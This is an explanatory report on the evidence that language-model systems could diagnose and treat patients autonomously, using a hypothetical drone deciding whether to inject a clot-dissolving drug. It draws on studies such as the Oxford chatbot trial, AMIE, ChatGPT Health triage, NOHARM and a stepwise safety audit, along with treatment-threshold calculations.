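| Measurements | The drone has no scanner that can show the aorta. | A loose electrode distorts the heart tracing. | The tracing shows a starved heart muscle, and the software assumes that a clot is the cause. |
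| Records | Without a radio link, the drone cannot fetch his file. | The file lists a drug that he stopped taking years ago. | The software takes the date of a recent operation for the date of a future one. |

Missing facts are the easiest to handle, since a designer can make the drone wait or ask again when a field is empty. False facts are harder to catch because they don't leave a field empty, which is also why a faulty glucose sensor is so dangerous in an insulin pump. If the drone misreads correct data, the error is harder still to catch, because checking the raw data won't reveal it.

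### What separates a heart attack from a torn aorta

The two diagnoses differ in whether the aorta's wall is torn. A CT scan with injected dye can show a tear directly, but a CT scanner is far too heavy for a small drone, so the drone has to rely on signs that suggest a tear without proving it.

The most useful question is how the pain began. Pain from a torn aorta usually starts abruptly, is at its worst almost at once, and may move into the back as the tear extends. Heart attack pain more often builds over several minutes. Both patterns have exceptions, so the man's answer can make one diagnosis more likely but can't confirm it.

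Examining the patient can add a second clue. A torn aorta sometimes narrows the artery that supplies one arm, which weakens the pulse and lowers the blood pressure in that arm. A clear difference between the arms is a strong warning, but many patients with a torn aorta don't have one, so equal readings would not show that the injection is safe.

The heart tracing is probably the easiest of these facts for a drone to obtain, but it can be misleading. A tear in the aorta close to the heart may block the opening of a coronary artery. The heart muscle is then short of blood, so the tracing can look like that of an ordinary heart attack. The injection may kill the man even if the electrodes work and the software recognises the pattern correctly.

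His life may therefore depend on whether the machine asks him one question and whether he answers it accurately.

### What people leave out: the Oxford study

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well exchanges between a chatbot and a person without medical training work. Researchers at the University of Oxford led the study, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

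Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness and revised them until they agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions each patient might have. The team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK to play the patients, each in up to two scenarios. It randomly assigned them to one of three language models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted health website.

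The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. The team collected its data between August and October 2024, so all three are more than two years old and well behind current systems. The team also tested the models without participants, giving them the full text of each scenario.

| Model | Named a relevant condition from the full text | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care from the full text |
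|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants did much worse than the models alone. Those with a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well on the level of care, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

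Information was lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they had the full text, which suggests that participants did not pass on everything in their scripts. Participants then left many of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and participants were poor at picking the right ones.

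An autonomous drone would avoid the second loss because it acts on its own conclusion without needing the patient to adopt it, which is a real advantage of autonomy. The first loss would remain, and the drone would also lose a safeguard, since some participants noticed that a model had gone wrong and corrected it.

The researchers read 30 transcripts closely and found that 16 of the conversations opened with only part of the necessary information. Participants mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person whose script described gallstones left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came.

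In a study by Bean and colleagues, two participants playing a patient with bleeding around the brain told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one added that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told that participant to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues describe this as inconsistent advice, which is fair, because a severe headache with a stiff neck is alarming however it starts. But GPT-4o could also have asked how the headache began.

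The participants were paid £2.25 to act from a script and were not in pain. It isn't clear which way this biases the result. A real patient knows more about his own pain than a script can include, but he may be too frightened to describe it well. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but think it is unclear whether those gains would carry over to real users.

Their own data give some support to their doubt. They gave the models licensing-exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. They also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their results for each scenario had no relationship to those of real people. A company that tested its drone only on simulated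 patients could become far too confident in the drone's history-taking.

### A machine that asks the questions: AMIE

If patients leave out information, the obvious remedy is a machine that asks them for it. Google developed the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) to hold diagnostic conversations. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried it on real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025.

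AMIE ran on Google's general Gemini 2.5 models, with no extra medical training. Throughout a conversation it keeps a summary of the patient, a ranked list of possible diagnoses, a list of gaps in its information and a draft plan. It chooses each question to fill those gaps. Before it presents any diagnosis, it summarises the facts it has gathered and invites the patient to correct them, which is a sensible way to catch misread facts.

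One hundred adults completed a text chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment at the clinic. Their clinician received the transcript and a summary, then saw them as usual. A doctor watched every chat live by screen-sharing and could stop it if there was a risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress, or potential clinical harm from the conversation, or if the patient asked.

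The supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats, which is encouraging, but by a standard statistical rule of thumb the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. They interjected three times. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient turned out not to have, and another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had treated the date of a past operation as a future date. That mistake was harmless in the clinic, but recent major surgery is a standard reason to withhold a clot-dissolving drug, so a drone that made the same mistake could inject a patient whose wounds had not healed.

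To measure accuracy, eight weeks after the visit, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output reviewed the charts of the 98 patients who kept their appointments and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included that diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 88 cases (90%). It was among the first three in 73 cases (75%) and first in 55 (56%).

The 90% figure matters most to a doctor preparing to see a patient, because a good list reminds them what to consider. For a drone that treats the first diagnosis on its list, the relevant figure is 56%, at least for conditions as varied as those in a primary care clinic. A drone that carries one drug for one disease might do better, because it only has to determine whether the patient should get that drug.

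Even these figures may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy. No test confirmed the diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases, and the clinicians who made those diagnoses had usually received AMIE's list beforehand, which may have influenced some of them. AMIE's performance is also hard to compare with the clinicians' because they could examine the patient and open the medical record, and AMIE could do neither. Doctors who did not know which diagnoses and plans were AMIE's rated the two sets as similar in quality, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective.

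The records were not always right. Two more patients dropped out of the study partway through because they turned out to have a pregnancy-related or mental health concern, which the study excluded. In both cases, the clinic's file gave a reason for the visit that did not match what the patient wanted to discuss. A machine that read the file without asking the patient why they had come would have started from the wrong problem.

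The study's greatest limitation for medical drones is its selection of patients. Clinic staff had already judged that none of them needed emergency care, so the study could not show whether AMIE would recognise an emergency. Participants also needed a laptop or desktop computer, tended to be younger than the clinic's usual patients, and knew that a doctor was watching. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the work.

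Newer systems have improved most clearly at taking complete histories. Doctors who reviewed AMIE's conversations rated the history of past illnesses as inadequate in only two of the 98 cases, and the medication history in one. AMIE asked patients for the information it needed, whereas participants in the Oxford study had to guess what a chatbot needed to know. The two studies used different people and different illnesses, so their results are not directly comparable.

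However, asking more questions did not help AMIE when its diagnoses were less accurate from the start. Brodeur and colleagues used another Gemini model to trace AMIE's diagnoses through each conversation. In successful conversations, the diagnoses were already more accurate after the first exchange and kept improving, while those in unsuccessful conversations did not improve. Doctors also tend to settle on an explanation too early.

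### Emergencies and ChatGPT Health

A mistake does the most harm to the patients whom the Boston clinic screened out. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York examined such cases in a study of ChatGPT Health, the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 23 February 2026, and Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls it the first independent safety evaluation of the tool.

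The American Academy of Family Physicians summarises a study of ChatGPT Health in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. Clinicians wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine, and the team presented each in 16 variations, for 960 responses. Three physicians independently assigned the cases to four levels of urgency. ChatGPT Health did well with the two middle levels but badly with the highest and lowest. It rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent.

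The emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed included diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and impending respiratory failure. The tool advised these patients to get an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. In Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, Ramaswamy says it handled textbook emergencies such as stroke well but performed worse where the danger was less obvious. In some cases, the tool identified the danger in its explanation but still recommended waiting, as it did for a patient with signs of early respiratory failure (DHInsights, 2026).

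A month later, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), three researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney, challenged the headline figure in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. They objected that the original prompts resembled an exam. Unlike ordinary users' messages, these prompts required the tool to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message, and answer even if it would normally ask a question first.

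The Sydney team wrote 17 cases of its own and gave them to five newer models, both in the exam format and as messages that a patient might type. Accuracy rose from 63.6% in the exam format to 70.1% with the patient-style messages. All five models recognised diabetic ketoacidosis every time in both formats. On a lay-language version of the asthma emergency, accuracy rose from 48% to 80%.

The team then isolated the effect of the letters by presenting the same asthma case 25 times in each format.

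| Model | Correct when it had to choose a letter | Correct in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

That is good evidence against treating 52% as the rate at which ChatGPT Health fails its real users. It does not show that the tool is safe, because the Sydney team could not test it; OpenAI did not offer it in their region. With the original study's exact prompts, the results depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 versions of both the asthma and the ketoacidosis case, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in seven of the asthma versions and nine of the ketoacidosis versions. Removing the restrictions from those prompts improved some models' results and worsened others'. Two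 of the five models under test also graded the answers to the patient-style prompts.

Even on the more favourable figures, the models were wrong about 30% of the time when given a single message. Fraile Navarro and colleagues expect them to do better in a full conversation, which the Boston study makes plausible, but they did not test this.

A drone would face a forced choice like the one in the exam. A chatbot can explain the danger in a paragraph and leave the reader to act on it, but a drone that treats patients has to turn its assessment into one of a few commands, such as inject or don't inject. Three of the five models gave the right advice in words but then chose the wrong letter, and a drone would carry out that wrong choice. Designers might reduce the problem by letting one model write its assessment freely and having separate software convert it into a command. They would then need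 to test that conversion as carefully as the diagnosis.

If a chatbot mistakes a minor illness for a serious one, its user makes an unnecessary trip to a doctor, but a drone that makes the same mistake might inject a man who only has indigestion.

### Confidence ratings as a safeguard

The available results suggest that a system's confidence often doesn't fall when facts are missing or wrong. A rule that the drone may treat only when its confidence is high may therefore not compensate for these errors.

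*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) describes a test in which chatbots assessed 112 written psychiatric cases and rated their own confidence. Of the 1,665 confidence ratings available, 95.6% were "high". The chatbots underrated 23 emergencies, each time with high confidence. A rule that withheld treatment unless confidence was high would not have prevented any of these errors.

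AMIE had a similar problem with real patients. Its confidence rose as each conversation went on, but Brodeur and colleagues found no link between its confidence and its accuracy. They point out that studies of doctors have found the same. However, a colleague, a nurse or a test result can contradict a doctor who is confidently wrong, but a drone without a radio link has only its own sensors to check against.

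A better rule would bar the drone from injecting the drug unless it had recorded how the pain began, compared both arms, and asked about blood thinners and recent operations. This checklist would catch missing facts regardless of the model's confidence. It would not catch false answers, and it would sometimes deny the drug to patients who needed it but could not speak.

### Examining a patient without hands

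Machines have made the least progress in examining patients. Cameras can count breaths from the movement of the chest and estimate the pulse from tiny changes in skin colour, and an infrared sensor can detect a fever. These readings help show how ill a patient is, but they are little help in detecting a torn aorta.

Checking the more informative signs usually requires touching the patient, with a cuff on each arm, fingers on each wrist, or an ultrasound probe against the chest. Even DARPA's MASH robot will depend on a medic for its external scans.

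Software has made more progress with images and files than with touch. In consultations with trained actors, earlier versions of AMIE handled clinical material other than text. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that later systems could examine patients through a device's camera, within the limits of a remote appointment. They also cite early work in which AI agents extracted useful information from electronic health records. A drone sent to a remote farm would need the man's record on board before it took off, so somebody would have to know who he was.

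While the man is awake, the drone could lower a blood-pressure cuff and talk him through putting it on one arm and then the other, much as dispatchers talk callers through using a defibrillator. This would take several minutes, and a cuff wrapped over a thick sleeve could give a false reading, but the measurements might reveal a difference in blood pressure between his arms that a camera could not detect.

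If the patient loses consciousness, the drone can no longer ask how the pain began, and nobody is there to fit a blood pressure cuff. It may still get a heart tracing if it can attach the electrodes itself, but a torn aorta can produce the same tracing as a heart attack.

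## Choosing a treatment and measuring possible harm

The drone's sensors will rarely show for certain whether the man on the farm has a blocked artery or a torn aorta. The drone must still inject the drug or withhold it, and either choice can kill him. To choose well, it has to compare the drug's benefit if he is having a heart attack with its harm if he is not, weighting each by the probability of that case.

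### The treatment threshold

In 1975 the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer turned that comparison into a formula for the treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating should do more good than harm on average. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives the formula, starting from the decision's four possible outcomes.

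| | The patient has the disease | The patient does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | U₁ | U₂ |
| Not treated | U₃ | U₄ |

Each U is a utility, a number for how good the outcome is. For the man on the farm it can simply be his chance of survival. The benefit of treating somebody who has the disease is B = U₁ − U₃, and the harm of treating somebody who does not is H = U₄ − U₂. If p is the probability that he has the disease, the expected results are:

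- with treatment: p × U₁ + (1 − p) × U₂
- without treatment: p × U₃ + (1 − p) × U₄

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves p × B − (1 − p) × H. Treatment is the better choice when that difference is above zero, which happens when

> p > H / (H + B)

If benefit and harm are equal, the threshold is 0.5. A fairly safe drug for a deadly disease has a very low threshold, so a doctor can reasonably give it on suspicion alone. The clot-dissolving drug has a very high threshold if the alternative diagnosis is a torn aorta.

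These numbers are illustrative and do not come from trials. Suppose the drug saves 3 of every 100 men having a heart attack (B = 0.03) and, of every 100 with a torn aorta, kills 40 who would otherwise have lived (H = 0.40). If the man has one of these two conditions, the threshold is 0.40 / 0.43, or about 0.93.

| Probability of a heart attack | Lives saved per 100 men injected | Lives lost per 100 men injected | Net result |
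|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.97 | 0.40 | about 2.6 saved |
| 0.93 | 2.79 | 2.80 | about even |
| 0.85 | 2.55 | 6.00 | about 3.5 lost |

At a probability of 0.85, the drone would have the right diagnosis in 85 of 100 men, but injecting them all would still increase the number of deaths. A machine that always treats the most likely disease would therefore do harm here, even though its diagnoses were usually right.

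A single observation can move the man from the top row to the bottom one. Suppose the heart tracing has put the probability of a heart attack at 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. He then says that the pain peaked within seconds and has moved into his back. If that description is 17 times as common with a torn aorta as with a heart attack, the odds fall to 99/17, or 5.8 to 1, and the probability to about 0.85. Any ratio above about 7.4 would have crossed the threshold.

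B, H and the figure of 17 were in the drone's database before take-off and did not change. The right choice reversed because of one sentence from the patient. If the drone never asks for that information, or he leaves it out as the participant in the Oxford study left out the sudden onset of her headache, the drone will make no error in its calculation and still inject him at 0.99.

### Where the formula needs care

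H is the drug's average harm across everything the man might have instead of a heart attack, and it can vary widely. If the only realistic alternative were indigestion, the drug might cause a fatal bleed in 1 in 100 men, and the threshold would be 0.01 / 0.04, or 0.25. If one in ten of the men without a heart attack had a torn aorta and the rest had indigestion, H would be 0.049 and the threshold about 0.62. The drone therefore needs a probability for each serious alternative, which a ranked list of diagnoses doesn't provide.

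The probability p also has to match how often patients have the disease. A system that reports 0.99 for a group of patients of whom only 85% have the disease will inject all of them, and 3.5 lives per 100 will be lost as a result. The chatbots that were highly confident about emergencies they had underrated are a bad sign, because the formula will turn a wrong probability into a firm instruction. A wrong value of B has the same effect. In 1988 a machine would have entered a positive benefit for encainide and calculated a precise threshold for a drug that was killing people, which is one reason to store the grade of the evidence beside the value of B.

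Patients may also disagree about how bad the harm is. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how bad a patient considers the harms of treatment relative to the outcome of the disease. The farm example counts only deaths, but the drug can also cause a brain bleed that leaves a man alive but severely disabled. If he considers the treatment's harms twice as bad as the example assumes, the threshold rises from 0.93 to 0.96. At a probability of 0.95, two men with identical readings should then get different treatment if only one of them holds this view. A drone can ask a conscious patient how bad he considers these harms, but for an unconscious patient it uses a weight its designers have already chosen.

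The formula applies only when having the disease and suffering its outcome are separate, as they are when an artery is already blocked and the outcome is death. With blood thinners after a first clot, the "disease" is the next clot, which is also the outcome the drug should prevent, so including it in both p and B would count it twice. For such cases, Djulbegovic and colleagues treat the diagnosis as certain and calculate a threshold for the risk of the outcome. This threshold is the harm of treatment divided by the share of outcomes it prevents. If a drug prevented 80% of new clots and caused an equally serious bleed in 2% of patients (again illustrative), treatment would be worthwhile once the risk of a new clot exceeded 2.5%. A machine that continued the man's care after the emergency would need this second formula.

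### Testing before treating

Besides treating or withholding treatment, the drone can usually gather more information first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) allows for this by replacing the single threshold with two. Below the "testing" threshold, a doctor should withhold treatment. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat at once. Between them, the doctor should test first and act on the result. Both thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks.

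Take the blood-pressure cuff that the drone lowers to the man so that he can measure both arms. Suppose the arms differ in 30% of men with a torn aorta and 5% of men with a heart attack, that the drone injects only if they match, and that the few minutes' delay costs 1 life in 1,000. With B and H as before, testing first gives an expected gain of

> p × 0.95 × 0.03 − (1 − p) × 0.70 × 0.40 − 0.001

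The first term is the benefit to heart attack patients whose readings match in both arms, and the second is the harm to torn-aorta patients whose readings also match. Comparing this gain with the gains from doing nothing and from injecting at once gives the two thresholds.

| Probability of a heart attack | Best choice in the example |
|---|---|
| Below 0.91 | Withhold the drug, because even matching arms would not be reassuring enough. |
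| 0.91 to 0.98 | Measure both arms and inject only if they match. |
| Above 0.98 | Inject at once, because the delay and the false alarms cost more than the check saves. |

At 0.95, measuring first saves about 1.2 lives per 100 men, compared with 0.85 for injecting at once. The gain is small because the test misses 70% of torn aortas. Skipping the check when the drone's confidence is very high, as in the last row of the table, is a good rule only if that confidence is justified. If the confidence is unreliable, a designer might sensibly require the cuff every time and accept the small loss.

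### How NOHARM rates medical advice

Nobody has reliable values of p, B and H for most of the actions a machine might recommend. Researchers can instead give a system a case and ask specialists how much harm its advice would cause if followed. NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) is a benchmark, or standard test, that does this on a large scale.

Its developers began with 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care from 2023 and 2024. In each, a primary care doctor had sent a question about a patient to a specialist, who answered from the chart without seeing the patient. The team selected 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and altered details so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then chose ten changes to each case that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history. The 100 cases and their 1,000 variants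 made up 1,100 tasks.

To find out what a system might plausibly recommend, the team had eight language models propose good and bad actions for each case. The models made 17,278 suggestions, which the team reduced to 4,249 distinct options. Three physicians independently rated every option on a scale from 1 to 9, giving 12,747 ratings.

| Rating | What it means | How a system can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
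| 7, 8 or 9 | The benefits outweigh the harms, so a system should recommend it. | Leaving it out is an error of omission: mild at 7, moderate at 8, severe at 9. |
| 4, 5 or 6 | The physicians consider it uncertain. | Neither choice counts as harmful. |
| 3, 2 or 1 | The harms outweigh the benefits, so a system should not recommend it. | Recommending it is an error of commission: mild at 3, moderate at 2, severe at 1. |

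An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Software based on language models then matched each system's free-text advice to the rated options. On a sample of 1,410 labels, the software agreed with physicians about as closely as the physicians agreed with each other.

One case involved a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer who had a severe reaction to an infusion of the drug nivolumab. She wanted to continue treatment, and her next dose was due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose, contacting her cancer specialist and referring her urgently to an allergy clinic. The grading software found no errors in this answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and protective drugs, which the team presents as an example of a weaker answer. Both answers are fluent and orderly, so a reader without specialist knowledge would struggle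 to tell which one could be fatal.

### What the systems got wrong

Researchers tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that use retrieval. Following the advice could cause severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

Doing nothing carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the language models. This supports the argument that an imperfect machine can be better than no care, but the result depends on the cases. Each one reached a specialist because a doctor thought that something might need doing, and in the other 63% there was no single omission that all three raters called severe. On a drone's call-outs, where some patients have only fainted, doing nothing might be considerably less harmful.

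That these systems' errors are mostly omissions is partly reassuring for a chatbot supervised by a doctor, who may add a missing test. A drone has no doctor to do this, so if it fails to ask about blood thinners, the omission leads directly to a dangerous injection. Errors of commission can also do far more harm than omissions. In the farm example, wrongly withholding the drug lowers a heart attack patient's chance of survival by 3 percentage points, while wrongly giving it to a man with a torn aorta lowers his by 40. Even if a system makes few errors of commission on a benchmark, the results may not show how it behaves when such an error is the main danger.

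ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* (2026) reports slightly different NOHARM figures, with severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases and omissions making up 76.6% of errors. These come from the benchmark's first version, and the newer figures support the same conclusion.

The four retrieval tools did better than the general models as a group. Their worst scores also fell less when the team changed details that should not have affected the advice. The team tracked each system's worst score on a case as the number of variants grew. Some fall is inevitable, because the lowest of eleven scores can't be higher than the first, and language models also vary from run to run. The worst score still matters for a drone, because all its patients will come with irrelevant details and its safety depends more on its bad answers than on its average.

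Studies disagree on whether retrieval tools are superior. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 outperformed two widely used clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on 1,000 test items. NOHARM used different questions and scoring, and prompts may explain part of the disagreement. In NOHARM, the general models gave their best answers only when instructed to be complete, while many of the clinical tools did better without that instruction. These results are not enough to conclude either that a searchable library on board makes a drone safe or that it is useless.

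### The limits of NOHARM

The developers describe their rates as indicators for a selected set of cases, and nobody followed the advice, so a severe-harm rate of 2.9% does not mean that the system would seriously harm 2.9% of patients.

The strict scoring of omissions probably makes the systems look worse than they are. If a system implied a step without stating it, the software often counted the step as missing. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which might not seem part of the question, even to a doctor. But the team also helped the systems by adding missing facts to the cases so that each contained enough information to answer, whereas AMIE's patients had to supply their facts in conversation, and the man on the farm may be too breathless to do so.

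For medical drones, the largest gap is in the kind of patient covered. The cases were puzzling but mostly non-urgent outpatient problems, presented as text and answered in a single message. A system could rank first without ever having read a heart tracing or made a decision in under a minute. The raters also worked mainly in academic hospitals, where specialist referrals are easy to get and therefore easy to recommend. On a farm with no radio link, nobody could act on advice to refer a patient urgently to cardiology, even when that advice is correct.

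### Physicians and models working together

The NOHARM team also ran a randomised study with 101 American physicians in general internal medicine, family medicine, emergency medicine and similar fields. Each physician wrote plans for six cases. They could use the internet and ordinary reference works but no AI for two cases, had a chat window to GPT-5.4 for two, and could use anything they liked for the other two. The team varied the order of the conditions so that practice or fatigue would not favour one of them, and graded all 606 plans the same way as the models' answers.

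The physicians wrote better plans with GPT-5.4 than without AI, but they still scored below many of the AI systems working alone. In the transcripts, physicians often left out appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had suggested, which explains much of the shortfall. Those who used it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and sending more was not associated with a better score.

An advocate of autonomous treatment could fairly argue from this result that if doctors discard good advice, a machine that acts on its own advice avoids that loss. It would also avoid the loss between chatbot and participant in the Oxford study. But the team also calculated how the physicians would have done if they had kept their own plans and added everything GPT-5.4 suggested. The combined plans would have beaten both the physicians and the model as they had used it, because the physicians' plans and the model's suggestions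 each included things that the other missed. Removing the physician would remove the physician's contributions too. The study also provides little evidence about the opposite failure, automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output without enough checking.

If no physician is available, a second model might do some of the reviewing. The team tried three arrangements: a model reviewing its own answer, a chain in which one model revised another's, and a group whose answers a final model combined. These did not always help, and the gains depended on having a strong model as the last reviewer. When the last reviewers were equally strong, having them review a different model's answer instead of their own raised the benchmark's main score by 2.6 percentage points. Models from different companies seem to make partly different mistakes, so one can catch what another misses.

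A drone could carry two models for this reason. Both would read the same sensors, though, and a loose electrode would mislead them together.

### Right diagnosis, unsafe steps

NOHARM tests one piece of advice at a time, with all the facts available, but treatment is usually a series of decisions, each made before the next result comes in. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether a system that ends with the correct diagnosis has made safe decisions along the way.

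The study replayed 300 cases in stages: 96 admissions to the heart department of a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 similar admissions from the American database MIMIC-IV, and 108 written teaching cases from the ASCENT collection. At each stage, a system received only the results that doctors could have had by then, plus its own earlier decisions. It had to give a working diagnosis, the tests and treatments to order, and where the patient should go next. The study tested seven systems on the Chinese cases and four on the others.

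A separate language model rated every decision for potential harm, from none to severe. A decision counted as potentially unsafe if it could plausibly cause moderate or severe harm. Because the model's ratings might be wrong, ten people with clinical backgrounds re-rated a sample of 300 complete sequences, with three people rating each one. Senior physicians settled the widest disagreements, and the team used the human ratings to correct the overall rates.

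| Source of cases | Sequences with an acceptable final diagnosis that included a potentially unsafe decision | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% | 42.9% to 66.9% |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% | 59.5% to 87.5% |
| ASCENT teaching cases | 39.6% | 25.8% to 55.3% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ran only on the Chinese cases. It reached an acceptable final diagnosis in 91.6% of those sequences, but 35.2% of the sequences with an acceptable diagnosis included a potentially unsafe decision. On the same cases, Gemma-3-27B got the final diagnosis right more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but its correct diagnoses also more often followed a potentially unsafe decision, so a buyer who ranked the two by diagnostic accuracy would get their order for safety wrong.

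Omissions were again the most common problem. In the Chinese cases, 42.0% of the failures that physicians identified were omissions of urgent actions, and 15.0% were premature closure (settling on an explanation too soon). The share of potentially unsafe decisions rose from 23.0% at admission to 29.0% at the last stage before discharge, even though more information was available by then.

A hospital has time to correct errors in some of these steps. If a system omits a test on Monday and orders it on Tuesday, the patient may not be harmed. The farm drone's most important step is an injection it cannot take back, so a correct diagnosis an hour later would come too late to prevent the patient's death.

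Chen and colleagues also ran the Chinese cases with all results available from the start, including those from later days. According to the rating model alone, the systems did no better on the final diagnosis, and about half of their intermediate decisions explicitly relied on results that did not yet exist. At admission, the two Gemma-based systems ordered fewer immediate tests and more treatments than when the facts arrived in stages. A drone maker that tests its software on finished case histories could therefore be rewarding it for treating too early.

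### What correcting the machine achieved

The second half of the audit tested how the system responded to feedback on the first decision in a sequence that appeared to need correcting. Everything up to that point was kept the same, and the system continued under four conditions: no feedback; a message only that its decision was not accepted and that it should reconsider; a correction that explained the problem, the right action and the reason; and the same correction in ordinary prose. People with clinical backgrounds rated what happened over the next two stages for 150 such errors, without knowing which feedback the system had received.

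| Feedback | Original error gone at the next stage | New, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem within two stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| "Not accepted; reconsider" | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Explained correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

The prose version fixed 72.6% of errors, so the format made almost no difference. The bare rejection barely helped. An overseer with only a stop button can prevent one action, but the system gets no information about what was wrong with it and will often propose it again.

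Explained corrections worked far better than bare rejections but caused more new problems. Only 39.6% of the errors ended with the original problem fixed, a reasonable decision in its place and no new danger within two stages. One likely reason is that the system kept relying on corrections that new results had made outdated. Claims that the current evidence did not support made up 21% of the new problems after an explained correction, compared with 13% after a bare rejection. The difference is modest, and identifying the cause will take further experiments, according to the paper.

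A language model drafted these corrections, not a doctor at the bedside, and human raters judged only 72% of them clinically valid. A good cardiologist might do better, but a doctor connected by radio might have ten seconds and write less.

The percentages also depend on judgments of harm, which raters made inconsistently. In a pilot, all ten raters judged the same 50 apparent errors. Their agreement on whether a decision could cause moderate or severe harm was 0.16, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The rating model labeled 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the human raters. When the human raters reviewed the 150 errors chosen for the correction experiment, they confirmed only 84 as errors. Among those 84, explained corrections still fixed far more errors than bare rejections and led to more new harm.

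As in NOHARM, no patient received any of this treatment, and the records continued as they had in real life, whatever the system decided. The MIMIC-IV patients had all survived without intensive care, so they were less ill than many of the people a drone would be sent to. The audit is good evidence that a correct diagnosis does not reliably lead to safe treatment, but it can't show how many deaths would result.

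### One error repeated a thousand times

Every rate so far is an average, and a doctor and a machine with the same average can be dangerous in different ways. Suppose 1,000 patients in different places have a torn aorta that looks like a heart attack on the tracing. Suppose each of 1,000 doctors has a 5% chance of missing the tear and injecting the drug, independently of the others. The drones all run the same model. Suppose there is a 5% chance that this model misreads the pattern, and that if it does, it misreads it in every patient.

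| | 1,000 doctors | 1,000 drones with one model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrong injections | 50 | 50 |
| What usually happens | Between 36 and 64 wrong injections | No wrong injections (95% chance) |
| The bad case | Slightly more than 64 | 1,000 wrong injections (5% chance) |
| Wrong injections expected if a second doctor or drone must agree | 2.5 | 50 |

If the injection kills 40% of these patients, as in the earlier example, the doctors' errors kill about 20 people, while the drones' errors kill either none or 400. A second doctor's opinion would prevent most of the 20 deaths, because both doctors are wrong in only 0.25% of cases (0.05 × 0.05). A second copy of the drones' model would prevent no deaths, because it gives the same answer as the first.

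Neither column is quite realistic. Doctors read the same textbooks and can all make the same mistake, as they did with antiarrhythmic drugs. Language models don't always give the same advice, and the NOHARM variants show that an irrelevant detail can change it. But some of their errors are extremely consistent, like Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong letter choices in the asthma test. The gain from using a different company's model as reviewer suggests that real systems fall between the two columns.

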